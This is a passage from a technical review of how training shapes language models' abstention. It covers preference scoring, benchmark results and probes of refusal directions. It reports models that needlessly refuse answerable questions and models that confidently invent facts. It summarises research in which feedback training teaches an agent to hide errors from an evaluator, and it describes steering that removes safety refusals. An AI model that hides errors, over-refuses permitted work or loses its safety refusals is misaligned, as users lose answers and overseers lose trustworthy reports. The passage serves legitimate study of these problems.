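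If an annotator cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, she prefers either kind to an abstention equally often. Then $w=1-c$, the term containing $p$ disappears, and her choices carry no information about the model's ability. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting uninformative preferences by asking annotators the same question twice and checking for consistency. This would not reliably detect the problem, because an annotator who always chooses the more confident reply is perfectly consistent.

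### Scoring abstention without knowing its cause

The claim that equal approval trains both kinds of abstention equally fails when graders can check answers. Suppose every abstention earns the same score $u$, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Answering is then worth $2p-1$ on average, so under Chow's rule the best policy abstains when

$$p<\frac{u+1}{2}.$$

With $u=0.2$, the threshold is 0.6, regardless of why the model abstains. Suppose the model has a forced accuracy of 0.1 on Kalai's birthday and 0.9 on the capital of Mauritania. Abstaining earns 0.2 on either question, while answering earns an average of −0.8 on the birthday and 0.8 on the capital. The best policy is therefore to abstain on the birthday question and answer the one about the capital.

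Training compares an abstention with the other answers to the same question, so the same score can make abstaining more likely relative to a false answer and less likely relative to a correct one. Under the optimum that Rafailov and colleagues derived for preference training, with $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the odds of abstaining rather than giving the false date "15 June" by $e^{(0.2+1)/0.5}$, or about 11. It multiplies the odds of abstaining rather than correctly answering "Nouakchott" by $e^{(0.2-1)/0.5}$, or about 0.2.

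A model might not reach the best policy, because $\beta$ also sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao notes that the usual penalty does not distinguish changes in calibration from other changes. He suggests looking for one that is small for corrections to calibration and large for other changes.

Now suppose graders cannot check answers and give all of them the same score $v$. The best policy abstains on every question if $u>v$ and answers every question if $u<v$. The model's accuracy when forced to answer no longer affects this choice. Confident-sounding answers may raise $v$ and a strong safety norm may raise $u$, but neither makes the model better at choosing which questions to answer.

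Most annotation probably falls between these extremes. Suppose annotators check a share $q$ of answers, chosen without regard to whether they are correct, and score the rest at $v$. The expected score for answering becomes $q(2p-1)+(1-q)v$, and the threshold is

$$t=\frac12\left(1+\frac{u-(1-q)v}{q}\right).$$

The table shows the threshold when abstaining earns $u=0.2$.

| Share of answers checked | Unchecked answers score 0 | Unchecked answers score 0.2 | Unchecked answers score 0.5 |
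|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 10% | Always abstain | 0.6 | Never abstain |

If annotators are suspicious of answers they haven't checked, the threshold rises until the model always abstains, and if they give such answers the benefit of the doubt, it falls until the model never abstains. Judging by the middle column, a simple precaution is to score an unchecked answer the same as an abstention. Checking fewer answers then weakens the signal without moving the threshold. Annotators could mark comparisons they couldn't check, and developers could treat these as ties or leave them out. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend excluding responses that express no real preference or giving them less weight.

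This remedy works less well if some topics are much harder to check than others. If annotators can check birthdays but not long proofs, the scores train the model to be selective about birthdays but provide almost no signal about when it should attempt a proof. The model might apply what it learned from birthdays to proofs, but the scores don't guarantee that it will.

### Where comparisons set the threshold

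Preference data record which reply an annotator chose but not the scores $u$, 1 and −1. Schulman made a related complaint about OpenAI's reward model, which ranked answers without an effective signal of how much better one was than another. If annotators always prefer a correct answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer, their ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1, because it does not determine how far apart the three scores are.

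The Bradley–Terry model infers these distances from how often annotators choose each reply. With $c=0.9$ and $w=0.7$, a correct answer scores $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$ above an abstention, and an abstention scores $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ above a wrong answer. The implied threshold is

$$t=\frac{0.85}{2.20+0.85}\approx0.28.$$

If annotators instead choose the correct answer 70% of the time and reject the wrong one 95% of the time, the threshold is about 0.78. Both groups usually choose the better reply, but a model trained on the first group's choices should answer many questions that one trained on the second group's should decline.

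The threshold therefore depends on how consistently annotators make each kind of choice, which may have little to do with how harmful a mistake would be. Annotators may choose correct answers more consistently than they reject wrong ones, because a source confirms the correct answers and errors are harder to spot. This would lower the threshold even if the developer thought false answers were very harmful. Preference training can make abstention depend on the model's ability, but the model may still be less cautious than its users need.

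### Pairs written by other models

Many preference datasets contain replies from models other than the one in training. Even if an annotator can check these replies perfectly, they show only what those other models can do. If another model has a forced accuracy of $p'$, the abstention wins with probability $w-p'(c+w-1)$, which does not include the trained model's own accuracy $p$.

The following table compares two topics. The model in training is weak on the first ($p=0.2$), where the demonstrator knows 90% of the answers and the other model gets 90% right. It is strong on the second ($p=0.9$), where the demonstrator knows 30% and the other model gets 20% right. Annotators who check answers have $c=0.9$ and $w=0.7$, and annotators who don't check choose an answer over an abstention 70% of the time.

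| Training data | Favour abstaining where the model is weak | Favour abstaining where the model is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 70% |
| The model's own replies, checked | 58% | 16% |
| The model's own replies, unchecked | 30% | 30% |
| Another model's replies, checked | 16% | 58% |

In the example, only checked comparisons of the model's own replies favour abstention more on topics where that model is weak. The example is deliberately unfavourable to the demonstrator and the other model. If they had difficulty with the same topics as the model being trained, their data would favour abstention in roughly the right places, but how closely would depend on how similar their abilities were to that model's.

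A separate reward model can reduce the problem. If it learns from other models' replies to recognise correct answers, it can score the trained model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, and the scores will then depend on $p$. This helps only to the extent that the reward model can recognise correct answers to questions it has not seen. Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs never samples new answers from the model being trained, so it cannot score that model's own attempts. It can teach a weak model to prefer a strong model's correct answer over "I don't know", which is Schulman's problem in a different kind of data.

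### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies the general problem of training on feedback from someone who does not see everything that matters. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages from the evaluator, who sees only a log. If she tends to assume that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, training teaches the agent to hide the messages.

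In their model, an evaluator sees an observation $o$ and forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about the hidden state $s$. If $G(s)$ is the true value of what happened, she judges $o$ by the value she expects,

$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s),$$

and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these expected values as scores. Ordinary preference training treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it optimises how good the outcome looks to her. Lang and colleagues show that the same applies to direct preference optimisation.

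In the paper's model, an annotator who cannot check an answer but thinks it has a probability $b$ of being correct scores it at $v=2b-1$. With $b=0.75$, an answer looks worth 0.5, so guessing Kalai's birthday appears better than abstaining, which scores 0.2, although the guess is correct with probability $p=0.1$ and its true expected value is −0.8. With $b=0.5$, an answer looks worth 0, so abstaining appears better even on the capital of Mauritania, where answering is worth 0.8.

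These errors match two failures that Lang and colleagues define by comparing a trained policy with the best one. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy looks better to the evaluator because it makes her overestimate its results more than she would the best policy's. Guessing the birthday meets this definition, which doesn't require intent to deceive. In overjustification, the trained policy makes her underestimate its results less than she would the best policy's, but its results are worse. Declining to name the capital meets this definition because the model avoids having the annotator undervalue a correct answer, but gives up an expected 0.6 points.

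Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. The state must fully determine the observation, and the policy must see the full state. The policy that looks best must not be truly best, and the truly best policy it is compared with must not also look best. For abstention, one can treat whether an answer is correct as a chance event after the model decides to answer. The state the model sees must then include $p$, but need not include whether this particular answer will be right.

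The gap between appearance and reality disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but a limited version is useful here. An annotator who knew that the model gets 10% of such birthdays right could set $b=0.1$ and score the answer at −0.8 without checking the date. When $b$ equals $p$ on every question, $v=2p-1$ and the threshold returns to 0.6. An annotator therefore doesn't need the correct answer to a question if she has a reliable record of the model's accuracy on it.

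### When the hidden cause does matter

Lang and colleagues also identify what developers cannot learn from feedback even when they know exactly what the annotator believes. Suppose an annotator thinks that an "I don't know" is equally likely to be capability-bounded or compliant. The reply is worth 0.2 to her whether she values the two at 0.6 and −0.2, at 0.2 each, or at −0.2 and 0.6. Her choices would be the same in each case, so preference data could not show which values she holds. This is a precise version of Ling and colleagues' claim that annotators cannot separate the two kinds of abstention.

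Lang and colleagues used simulated evaluators and two software-installation tasks to test whether it helps to account for what the evaluator can see. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of the four cases they report. Training that used the evaluator's known beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were consistent with several sets of values, and training produced a policy that hid errors. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices did not determine the values in that case either.

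This ambiguity is harmless for the decision to answer or abstain as long as the developer cares only about outcomes. A needless abstention deprives the user of an answer she could have had, and the score for a checked answer already reflects that loss. The cause matters when the developer wants the model to give a true reason for abstaining, because a user who reads "the facts do not settle this" will act differently from one who reads "I could not work this out". A grader who sees only the reply can often check whether the facts settle the question, but not whether the model declined for that reason. When Ling and colleagues asked models to explain their needless abstentions, the models attributed nearly all of them to the question, not to their own difficulty with it.

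The cause also matters when two rules produce nearly the same behaviour in training. Suppose a training set has 100 questions that offer "Unknown" and 100 that don't. The model has a forced accuracy of 0.1 on 90 of the questions with the option, and 0.9 on all the others. Abstaining earns 0.2 as before. A policy that abstains only when forced accuracy is low scores 106 points in total, while one that abstains whenever the option appears scores 100. Even perfect checking gives only a weak incentive to learn the better rule, and a model might learn the other one if the option is easier to detect than its own uncertainty.

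A developer can reduce this risk by varying the option independently of difficulty. If half of each group of 100 questions has a forced accuracy of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a model that follows its ability scores 100 points and one that follows the option scores 20. The grader still does not see why the model abstained, but the two causes now lead to very different scores.

Annotators can also reward compliance directly. If a prompt offers "Unknown", they may treat choosing it as following instructions and score it at 0.6, but score an unprompted abstention at 0.2. The best policy then answers only when forced accuracy is above 0.8 if the option is present, or above 0.6 if it is absent. A model with a forced accuracy of 0.7 should therefore abstain only when the option is offered. This produces compliant abstention even if annotators check every answer. Annotators could avoid it by scoring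 abstentions the same way in both prompts.

### What the model must know about its own accuracy

A model can follow a threshold only if it has a signal that varies with $p$. The grader never has to measure this signal, since training can reward the model for abstaining when it is low. But if the model has no information about which questions it is likely to get right, it can do no better than treat them all alike.

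Suppose a model's forced accuracy is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, and abstaining earns 0.2 points. A model that can tell the easy questions from the hard ones answers the easy ones, abstains on the hard ones and averages 0.5 points per question. A model that can't tell them apart has an expected accuracy of 0.5 on every question, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so it always abstains and averages 0.2. If a model classifies questions correctly 80% of the time, its expected accuracy is 0.74 on those it classifies as easy and 0.26 on the rest, so it answers only the former and averages 0.34.

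This last model has learned the best policy for the information it has, yet it declines ten questions on which it has a 90% chance of being right. It abstains because it is underconfident, but someone who reran the ten questions might wrongly conclude that it was following a norm.

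## Which training stages change how models abstain

If preference training causes undifferentiated abstention, a model should decline more of the questions it could answer after that stage than before it. Researchers can check this when a developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage. Ling and colleagues' results for Olmo-3 point to supervised fine-tuning instead. Experiments on other models suggest that either stage can cause the problem, and that the content and format of the training examples matter more than the training method.

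### Successive checkpoints of Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released a checkpoint after each of three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *AbstentionBench* compares all three checkpoints with the base model. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and labels each question by whether a model should abstain. Its main measure is recall, the share of questions labelled for abstention on which the model abstains. Its language-model judge matched human labels on 88% of a test sample.

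| Checkpoint | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| After DPO | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Abstention rose most during preference training, by about ten points at both model sizes, and accuracy rose too. Recall fell by one or two points in the last stage, but a change that small could be noise, since it comes from a single run scored by an imperfect judge.

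Part of the rise in average recall may come from training on examples similar to the benchmark's questions. Tülu's training data include examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and seven of the benchmark's question sets come from the same collection. But recall on questions that leave out necessary context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

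These results show little sign that preference training made the models abstain indiscriminately. The benchmark also reports precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on questions labelled for abstention. Precision was close to 1 on most datasets for the leading models tested. Among the Tülu checkpoints, it worsened on questions about recent events, where the models abstained too often.

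### Why higher recall does not show better separation

The benchmark covers six situations in which a model should abstain:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer has changed since the model's training data ended;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary fact;
- the user's intention is unclear.

In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers made similar questions from math and science tests by deleting everything before the final question.

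Only the questions with outdated answers concern what a model could have learned. In the other five situations, the question itself is defective, and a more capable model should abstain too. High recall therefore shows that a model recognises defective questions, which is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the model declines sound questions it would get wrong.

Precision does not fill this gap, because it counts an abstention on any answerable question as an error. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and two models could each answer 60 of the answerable ones correctly. Both abstain on all the unanswerable questions. The first also abstains on the 40 answerable questions it would get wrong, while the second abstains on 40 it would get right. Each has a recall of 1 and a precision of 100/140, or 0.71, although the first model's extra abstentions are capability-bounded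 and the second's are needless. Their accuracy on the questions they answer would differ, but such a difference could also mean that one model knows more.

Recall can also rise without training. *AbstentionBench* raised it with a system prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question faulty requests. Precision barely fell, so the prompt was useful, but it probably did not give the models any new ability to judge their own knowledge.

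### Training for reasoning

*AbstentionBench* compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell from 0.66 in Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 in DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 0.71 in Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.43 in s1.1. The average fall is 24 percentage points, which matches the benchmark's headline figure of a 24% average drop.

Developers produced both reasoning models by fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models, so the drop is evidence about this kind of supervised fine-tuning and only indirectly about training with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained by other means, had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69.

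The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces, then gave a definite final answer. On some mathematics questions with missing information, s1.1 made up the missing facts. Letting it reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstained stayed level or fell. The results on these questions suggest that the models failed to act on doubt more than they lacked it, although a written trace may not show what determined the answer.

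*Omni-Persona* (2026), a study of assistants that use a person's images, audio and text, found a similar shift towards answering. Training with verifiable rewards made every model tested better at answering answerable questions, but the models also abstained less when they should have, and none became better calibrated. The training rewarded finding and using the right information, so the result fits the incentive that Mohamadi and colleagues identified.

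*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks how often the 8B model gives confident wrong answers across the same Tülu 3 stages. After the final stage, 3.83% of its replies to 22,267 questions were confident wrong answers. That was 13.7 times the base model's rate (implying about 0.3%) and 37% above the rate after DPO (implying about 2.8%). Over post-training, the model therefore became more willing to abstain on defective questions but also more likely to be confidently wrong on others.

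The same training can change abstention in opposite directions on easy and hard versions of one task. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions about facts that change over time, such as who held an office in a given year. Supervised fine-tuning meant to teach abstention turned over-cautious models into overconfident ones. Reinforcement learning then increased correct abstentions on the easy set, but on the hard set the model avoided abstaining and answered many more questions that it should have declined.

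### A model that learned to take the option

The clearest case of preference training producing needless abstention comes from a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) added the choice "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, all of which have answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original model chose that option 7.1% of the time, while a version trained with DPO, a preference-training method, chose it 86.5% of the time.

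The preference data came from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A BBQ question might mention a 29-year-old and a 78-year-old and ask which of them is bad with computers. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to tell, so "unknown" is correct. The other version adds a sentence that makes the answer clear. Rath took 1,387 matched pairs of questions from parts of BBQ kept out of the evaluation and made one preference pair from each question, 2,774 in all. The preferred reply was the letter for "unknown" on the ambiguous questions and the letter for the correct person on the others.

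These preferences were correct, and no annotator had to guess why a model had abstained. Half the pairs rewarded abstention and half rewarded answering. The trained model still learned to abstain too often. It chose "unknown" on 99.8% of ambiguous BBQ questions, but it named a person on only 34% of the questions whose text pointed to the non-stereotyped answer. This is probably because the model had trouble using the added sentence to tell the two versions apart. Before preference training, it got only 57% of those questions right.

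Rath used several controls to find the source of the habit. The main control was the same small model fine-tuned on 51,760 ordinary prompts, with replies that Rath describes as human-written. DPO started from this control, so the difference between the control and the DPO model is due to the preference stage. Rath trained other versions on BBQ examples through supervised fine-tuning.

| SmolLM2-1.7B version | Chose the option on ARC-Challenge | Accuracy lost when the option was added | Chose it on MMLU |
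|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.1% | −1 point | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuned control | 6.0% | 5 points | 8.6% |
| DPO on BBQ pairs | 86.5% | 49 points | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning with 0.5% BBQ examples | 38.7% | 19 points | 33.4% |
| Fine-tuning with 5% BBQ examples in mixed formats | 4.9% | 5 points | 7.1% |

The lost accuracy gives an estimate of how often the DPO model would have been right on the questions it declined. It chose "Cannot be determined" on 86.5% of questions. If its other answers stayed the same, the 49 lost points all came from those questions, and it would have answered about 57% of them correctly if forced to choose. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so if the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew the answers to about 42% of the questions it declined.

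DPO had the strongest effect, but supervised fine-tuning caused the same problem. The training data for the 0.5% version contained only 260 BBQ examples among more than 50,000 ordinary ones. Another version was fine-tuned on examples in which the correct reply was always the letter for "unknown", with no answerable counterparts. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, it chose the option to abstain 95% of the time, and it scored 75% without that option and 4% with it.

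Varying the format of the examples largely removed the habit. In the mixed version, some BBQ replies were letters, others were free text, and some questions had their options shuffled. The model trained on this version took the option on ARC-Challenge slightly less often than the control. It kept few of the original model's correct refusals on BBQ, but the result suggests that a repeated answer format can matter more than the preference objective.

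The comparison between DPO and supervised fine-tuning is uneven because the DPO stage used only BBQ pairs, while the fine-tuned versions mixed BBQ examples with many more ordinary replies. Rath also trained only one DPO model and ran each probe once. The experiment shows that preference training on correct labels can make a model abstain needlessly, but not that ordinary preference data usually has this effect.

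### Lost refusals, sampling noise and capture

Rath separates three reasons an abstention rate can change. In refusal loss, the trained model gives a stereotyped answer to a question that the original model declined. Sampling churn is the same change between two runs of an untrained model, which happens because the model chooses its replies partly at random. In option capture, the model chooses "unknown" whenever that is one of the options.

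Churn between runs of the same model can be large. When Rath ran SmolLM2-1.7B repeatedly without training it further, 14.5% of its refusals on ambiguous BBQ questions became stereotyped answers in another run. The rate was 27% for OLMo-2-1B and below 1% for two other models that refused more consistently. A researcher who compared only one run of OLMo-2-1B before training with one run afterwards could mistake this noise for serious damage. Rath therefore subtracts the rate measured without further training before attributing a loss to training.

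Capture, by contrast, makes a damaged model look good. The DPO model had no measurable refusal loss on ambiguous questions because it almost always declined them. The damage appears only on answerable questions, where its accuracy fell sharply when the option to abstain was present. Recall on *AbstentionBench* would have the same problem, since a model that always declines gets a perfect score.

Ordinary fine-tuning made one model abstain more and two abstain less. Fine-tuning with the standard prompts and no added abstention examples raised the share of ARC-Challenge questions on which Phi-3.5-mini chose the abstention option from 3.5% to 20.1%. The same recipe lowered it from 58.8% to 20.0% for OLMo-2-1B and from 93.4% to 14.3% for a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2. The effect of a training stage therefore depends partly on the model's existing habits.

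### Changing individual fine-tuning examples

Comparing stages shows when behaviour changed but not which examples changed it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for those examples in supervised fine-tuning data. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. For a training example $z$ and a measure of behaviour $f$, the estimate is

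$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is its loss on the example and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would increase $f$. Here, $f$ was the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

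The researchers ranked 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data by their predicted effect on abstention and selected 1,600 from each end of the ranking. One example predicted to discourage abstention asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original reply gave a vague comparison. They then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their replies.

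Deleting or doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the replies worked much better. Replacing them with abstentions increased abstention, and replacing them with statements of willingness to help reduced it. These changes were larger than when the researchers rewrote randomly chosen examples. Apparently, removing a bluffing demonstration does little if the model still learns to answer from thousands of others, whereas an explicit abstention gives it something new to imitate.

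The following table shows results for the largest model, OLMo2-7B. "Correct decisions" is the share of questions on which the model rightly chose to answer or abstain, whether or not its answer was true.

| Replies rewritten as abstentions | Recall | Precision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.770 | 0.701 |
| Random examples | 0.502 | 0.727 | 0.695 |
| Examples predicted to encourage abstention | 0.597 | 0.707 | 0.702 |
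| Examples predicted to discourage abstention | 0.633 | 0.677 | 0.700 |

Rewriting the selected 2.5% of the data raised recall by as much as 16 points, but it changed the share of correct decisions by less than 1.5 points in all four models. For the model in the last row, the rates work out to roughly seven more correct abstentions and seven more incorrect ones per 100 questions.

Luo and colleagues interpret the change as targeted, because the gains were largest on the two kinds of question used to choose the examples and the balance of recall and precision was better than with random rewriting. This interpretation fairly describes where abstention increased, but the results don't show that the models became better overall at deciding when to abstain. The method did little to teach this, since the replacement replies came from a pool of 80 generic abstentions that could follow any instruction,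 including one the model could have carried out.

Fine-tuning a model on examples that reflect what it knows can make it abstain more often than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on 3,468 conversations. After ordinary fine-tuning, it declined 4 of 500 requests for a biography. The researchers then removed from the training replies any claims that the base model could not consistently recall, and replaced a reply with a refusal when too little of it remained. A model trained on this version declined 252 of the 500 requests. In the biographies that were written, the share of claims that were supported rose from 36% to 56%.

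Almost all of these refusals concerned people the ordinarily trained model had made false claims about, so the model abstained roughly when it could not answer correctly. However, the number of supported claims fell by about half, and on another test the model declined some requests about well-known subjects. Even so, its abstention was fairly selective, whereas the same training stage led to indiscriminate abstention in Rath's experiment.

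Copying good examples of abstention may not be enough to teach a model when to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Fine-tuning produced the most refusals of unanswerable questions, but also the highest rate of false refusals among the trained models and a clear drop in performance on answerable questions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded appropriate abstention gave a better balance. Unlike the training in *Omni-Persona*, both methods used verifiable rewards or examples designed to teach abstention, so the two papers' opposite results for reinforcement learning do not contradict each other.

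### Abstention rates and forced accuracy

The models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest frontier models may behave differently. The shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers that factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA record are not enough to find out, because they don't show whether a model could have answered the questions it declined. Suppose two models each answer 40% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly, and decline the other half. If forced to answer the declined questions, one would get 10% right and the other 80%. Their published scores would be identical, although the second model could have correctly answered another 40% of the test.

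Kalai and colleagues' rerun of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA nearly supplies the missing figure for that model, and Rath's comparison with and without the option to abstain does the same for the small models. Running such a test on the checkpoints before and after each training stage would show whether the stage changed how often a model abstains, how well it chooses which questions to decline, or both.

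## Whether a model represents the reasons for abstaining separately

A reward can teach a model to abstain based on its ability only if the model has some signal of which questions it would get wrong. With open models, researchers can look for this signal directly in the numbers a model computes before it writes its reply.

The results bear on three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that a model contains information about whether it can answer, that this information is distinct from the signal for refusing harmful requests, and that this information controls whether the model abstains.

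### Hidden states, probes and directions

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state (a list of numbers) for every token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Most studies use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a model's hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label, such as "unanswerable", if the total is high enough. Researchers choose the weights using some questions and test the probe on others. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it.

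A simpler method is to average the hidden states $h$ for prompts the model should decline, do the same for prompts it should answer, and subtract:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{decline}}-\bar h_{\text{answer}}.$$

The result is a difference-in-means direction. Researchers compare two directions $a$ and $b$ by their cosine, $a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.2, moving a hidden state 10 units along one direction also moves it 2 units along the other. Unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions have a cosine close to 0.

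Researchers test whether a direction controls abstention by adding it to the model's hidden state, or removing it, while the model writes. They then measure whether the model abstains more or less often. Adding a direction this way is called steering.

### Information about whether the model can answer

Models' hidden states indicate quite reliably whether a problem has no solution. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, mathematics and programming problems that break a formal rule. One problem asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models often answered anyway, giving 0 for the cotangent. Yet a single direction in the hidden state scored a random impossible problem higher than a random solvable one 94% of the time on average. Difficulty does not explain this, because the same method was much worse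 at separating hard problems from easy ones.

However, these problems are defective, and a more capable model should decline them too. Information about a model's own ignorance is more relevant to rewarding capability-bounded abstention. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) found that probes on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A name like Norlandia may be recognizable as invented, but the model's activity also separated well-known real entities from obscure ones almost perfectly. Still, an entity's obscurity only roughly predicts the model's accuracy when it is forced to answer.

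An informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that a model's information about whether a question is answerable may have little effect on its reply. A probe separated the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. But the model declined 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones. The unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the probe's "unanswerable" side than those it declined. A small model judged the replies, so the rates at which the model declined are approximate. The probe may also have picked up differences in style, because SelfAware's answerable questions come from existing tests and its unanswerable ones were written separately.

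In many probing studies, a probe's success may only reflect cues in the prompt. If a question mentions 2026, for example, a classifier can guess from the text alone that a model trained earlier will not know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compares probes with classifiers that saw only features of the prompt, such as its words, length, topic and expected difficulty. Its 784 questions include obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff, which a model might well get wrong even though the date gives no hint of this.

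For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse or give a false answer 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prompt classifier. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and a negligible 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. But when predicting whether an answer would be correct, Qwen's probe beat the prompt classifiers by at most 3 points, which is within the noise, and it did slightly worse than they did on the obscure questions.

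Qwen's behaviour was consistent with this. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that a cue in the question triggered the refusals, not uncertainty about the answer. The cue is useful because the model was usually wrong about recent events, but refusing in response to it is different from refusing based on whether the model can answer.

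Llama 3.2 3B had a much stronger correctness signal. Its probe beat the prompt classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions. It also kept most of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. He points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This might mean that training a model on its own errors strengthens the signal, but the models differ in many other ways, and Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, including Llama's.

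Some errors may leave little trace for a probe or a reward to use. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that do not. A model makes the first kind of error, an association-based one, if it has read a lot about someone and gives the city where she worked as her birthplace. In the paper's experiments, a Llama model trained to refuse questions that produced the other kind of error refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that produced association-based errors. When trained on questions that produced association-based errors, it still refused only 33% of new ones of the same kind. The paper attributes this to hidden states that vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a general rule.

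### How far knowledge and safety refusals overlap

Arditi and co-authors showed in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Researchers have since tested whether it also controls other kinds of abstention.

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, compared safety refusal with abstention for lack of knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the directions associated with them were nearly perpendicular. When he weakened the safety direction, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%, while abstention for lack of knowledge rose from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the model can lose most of its safety refusal and still abstain when it lacks knowledge. A probe also identified the missing-knowledge cases perfectly, but removing the corresponding direction had only a weak effect,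 so the experiment does not show that this direction controls abstention.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in the phrase that makes abstaining appropriate. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because several films have that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real entity with an invented one, and for safety, they replaced a harmful task with a harmless one. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction for each reason changed how often the model abstained for that reason. This is evidence that the directions control abstention as well as being present in the model.

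Steering also had side effects on other kinds of abstention. Steering along the missing-knowledge or safety direction affected all three kinds, while the ambiguity direction affected abstention for missing knowledge but not for safety. In one case, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B who played a made-up character in a real film. The model at first could not recall her, but it invented an actress when they suppressed the safety direction.

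In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found far more overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic with similar wording. In each set, one prompt is about something fictional or unsupported, one is a comparable but harmful or sensitive request, and two are harmless controls. They tested three chat models and a version of each that was further trained in both kinds of refusal.

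| Study | Model | Compared with safety refusal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Missing knowledge | 0.05 on average over layers, at most 0.18 |
| Du and Hu | 11 models | Impossible problems | 0.09 on average |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Ambiguous question | 0.09 |
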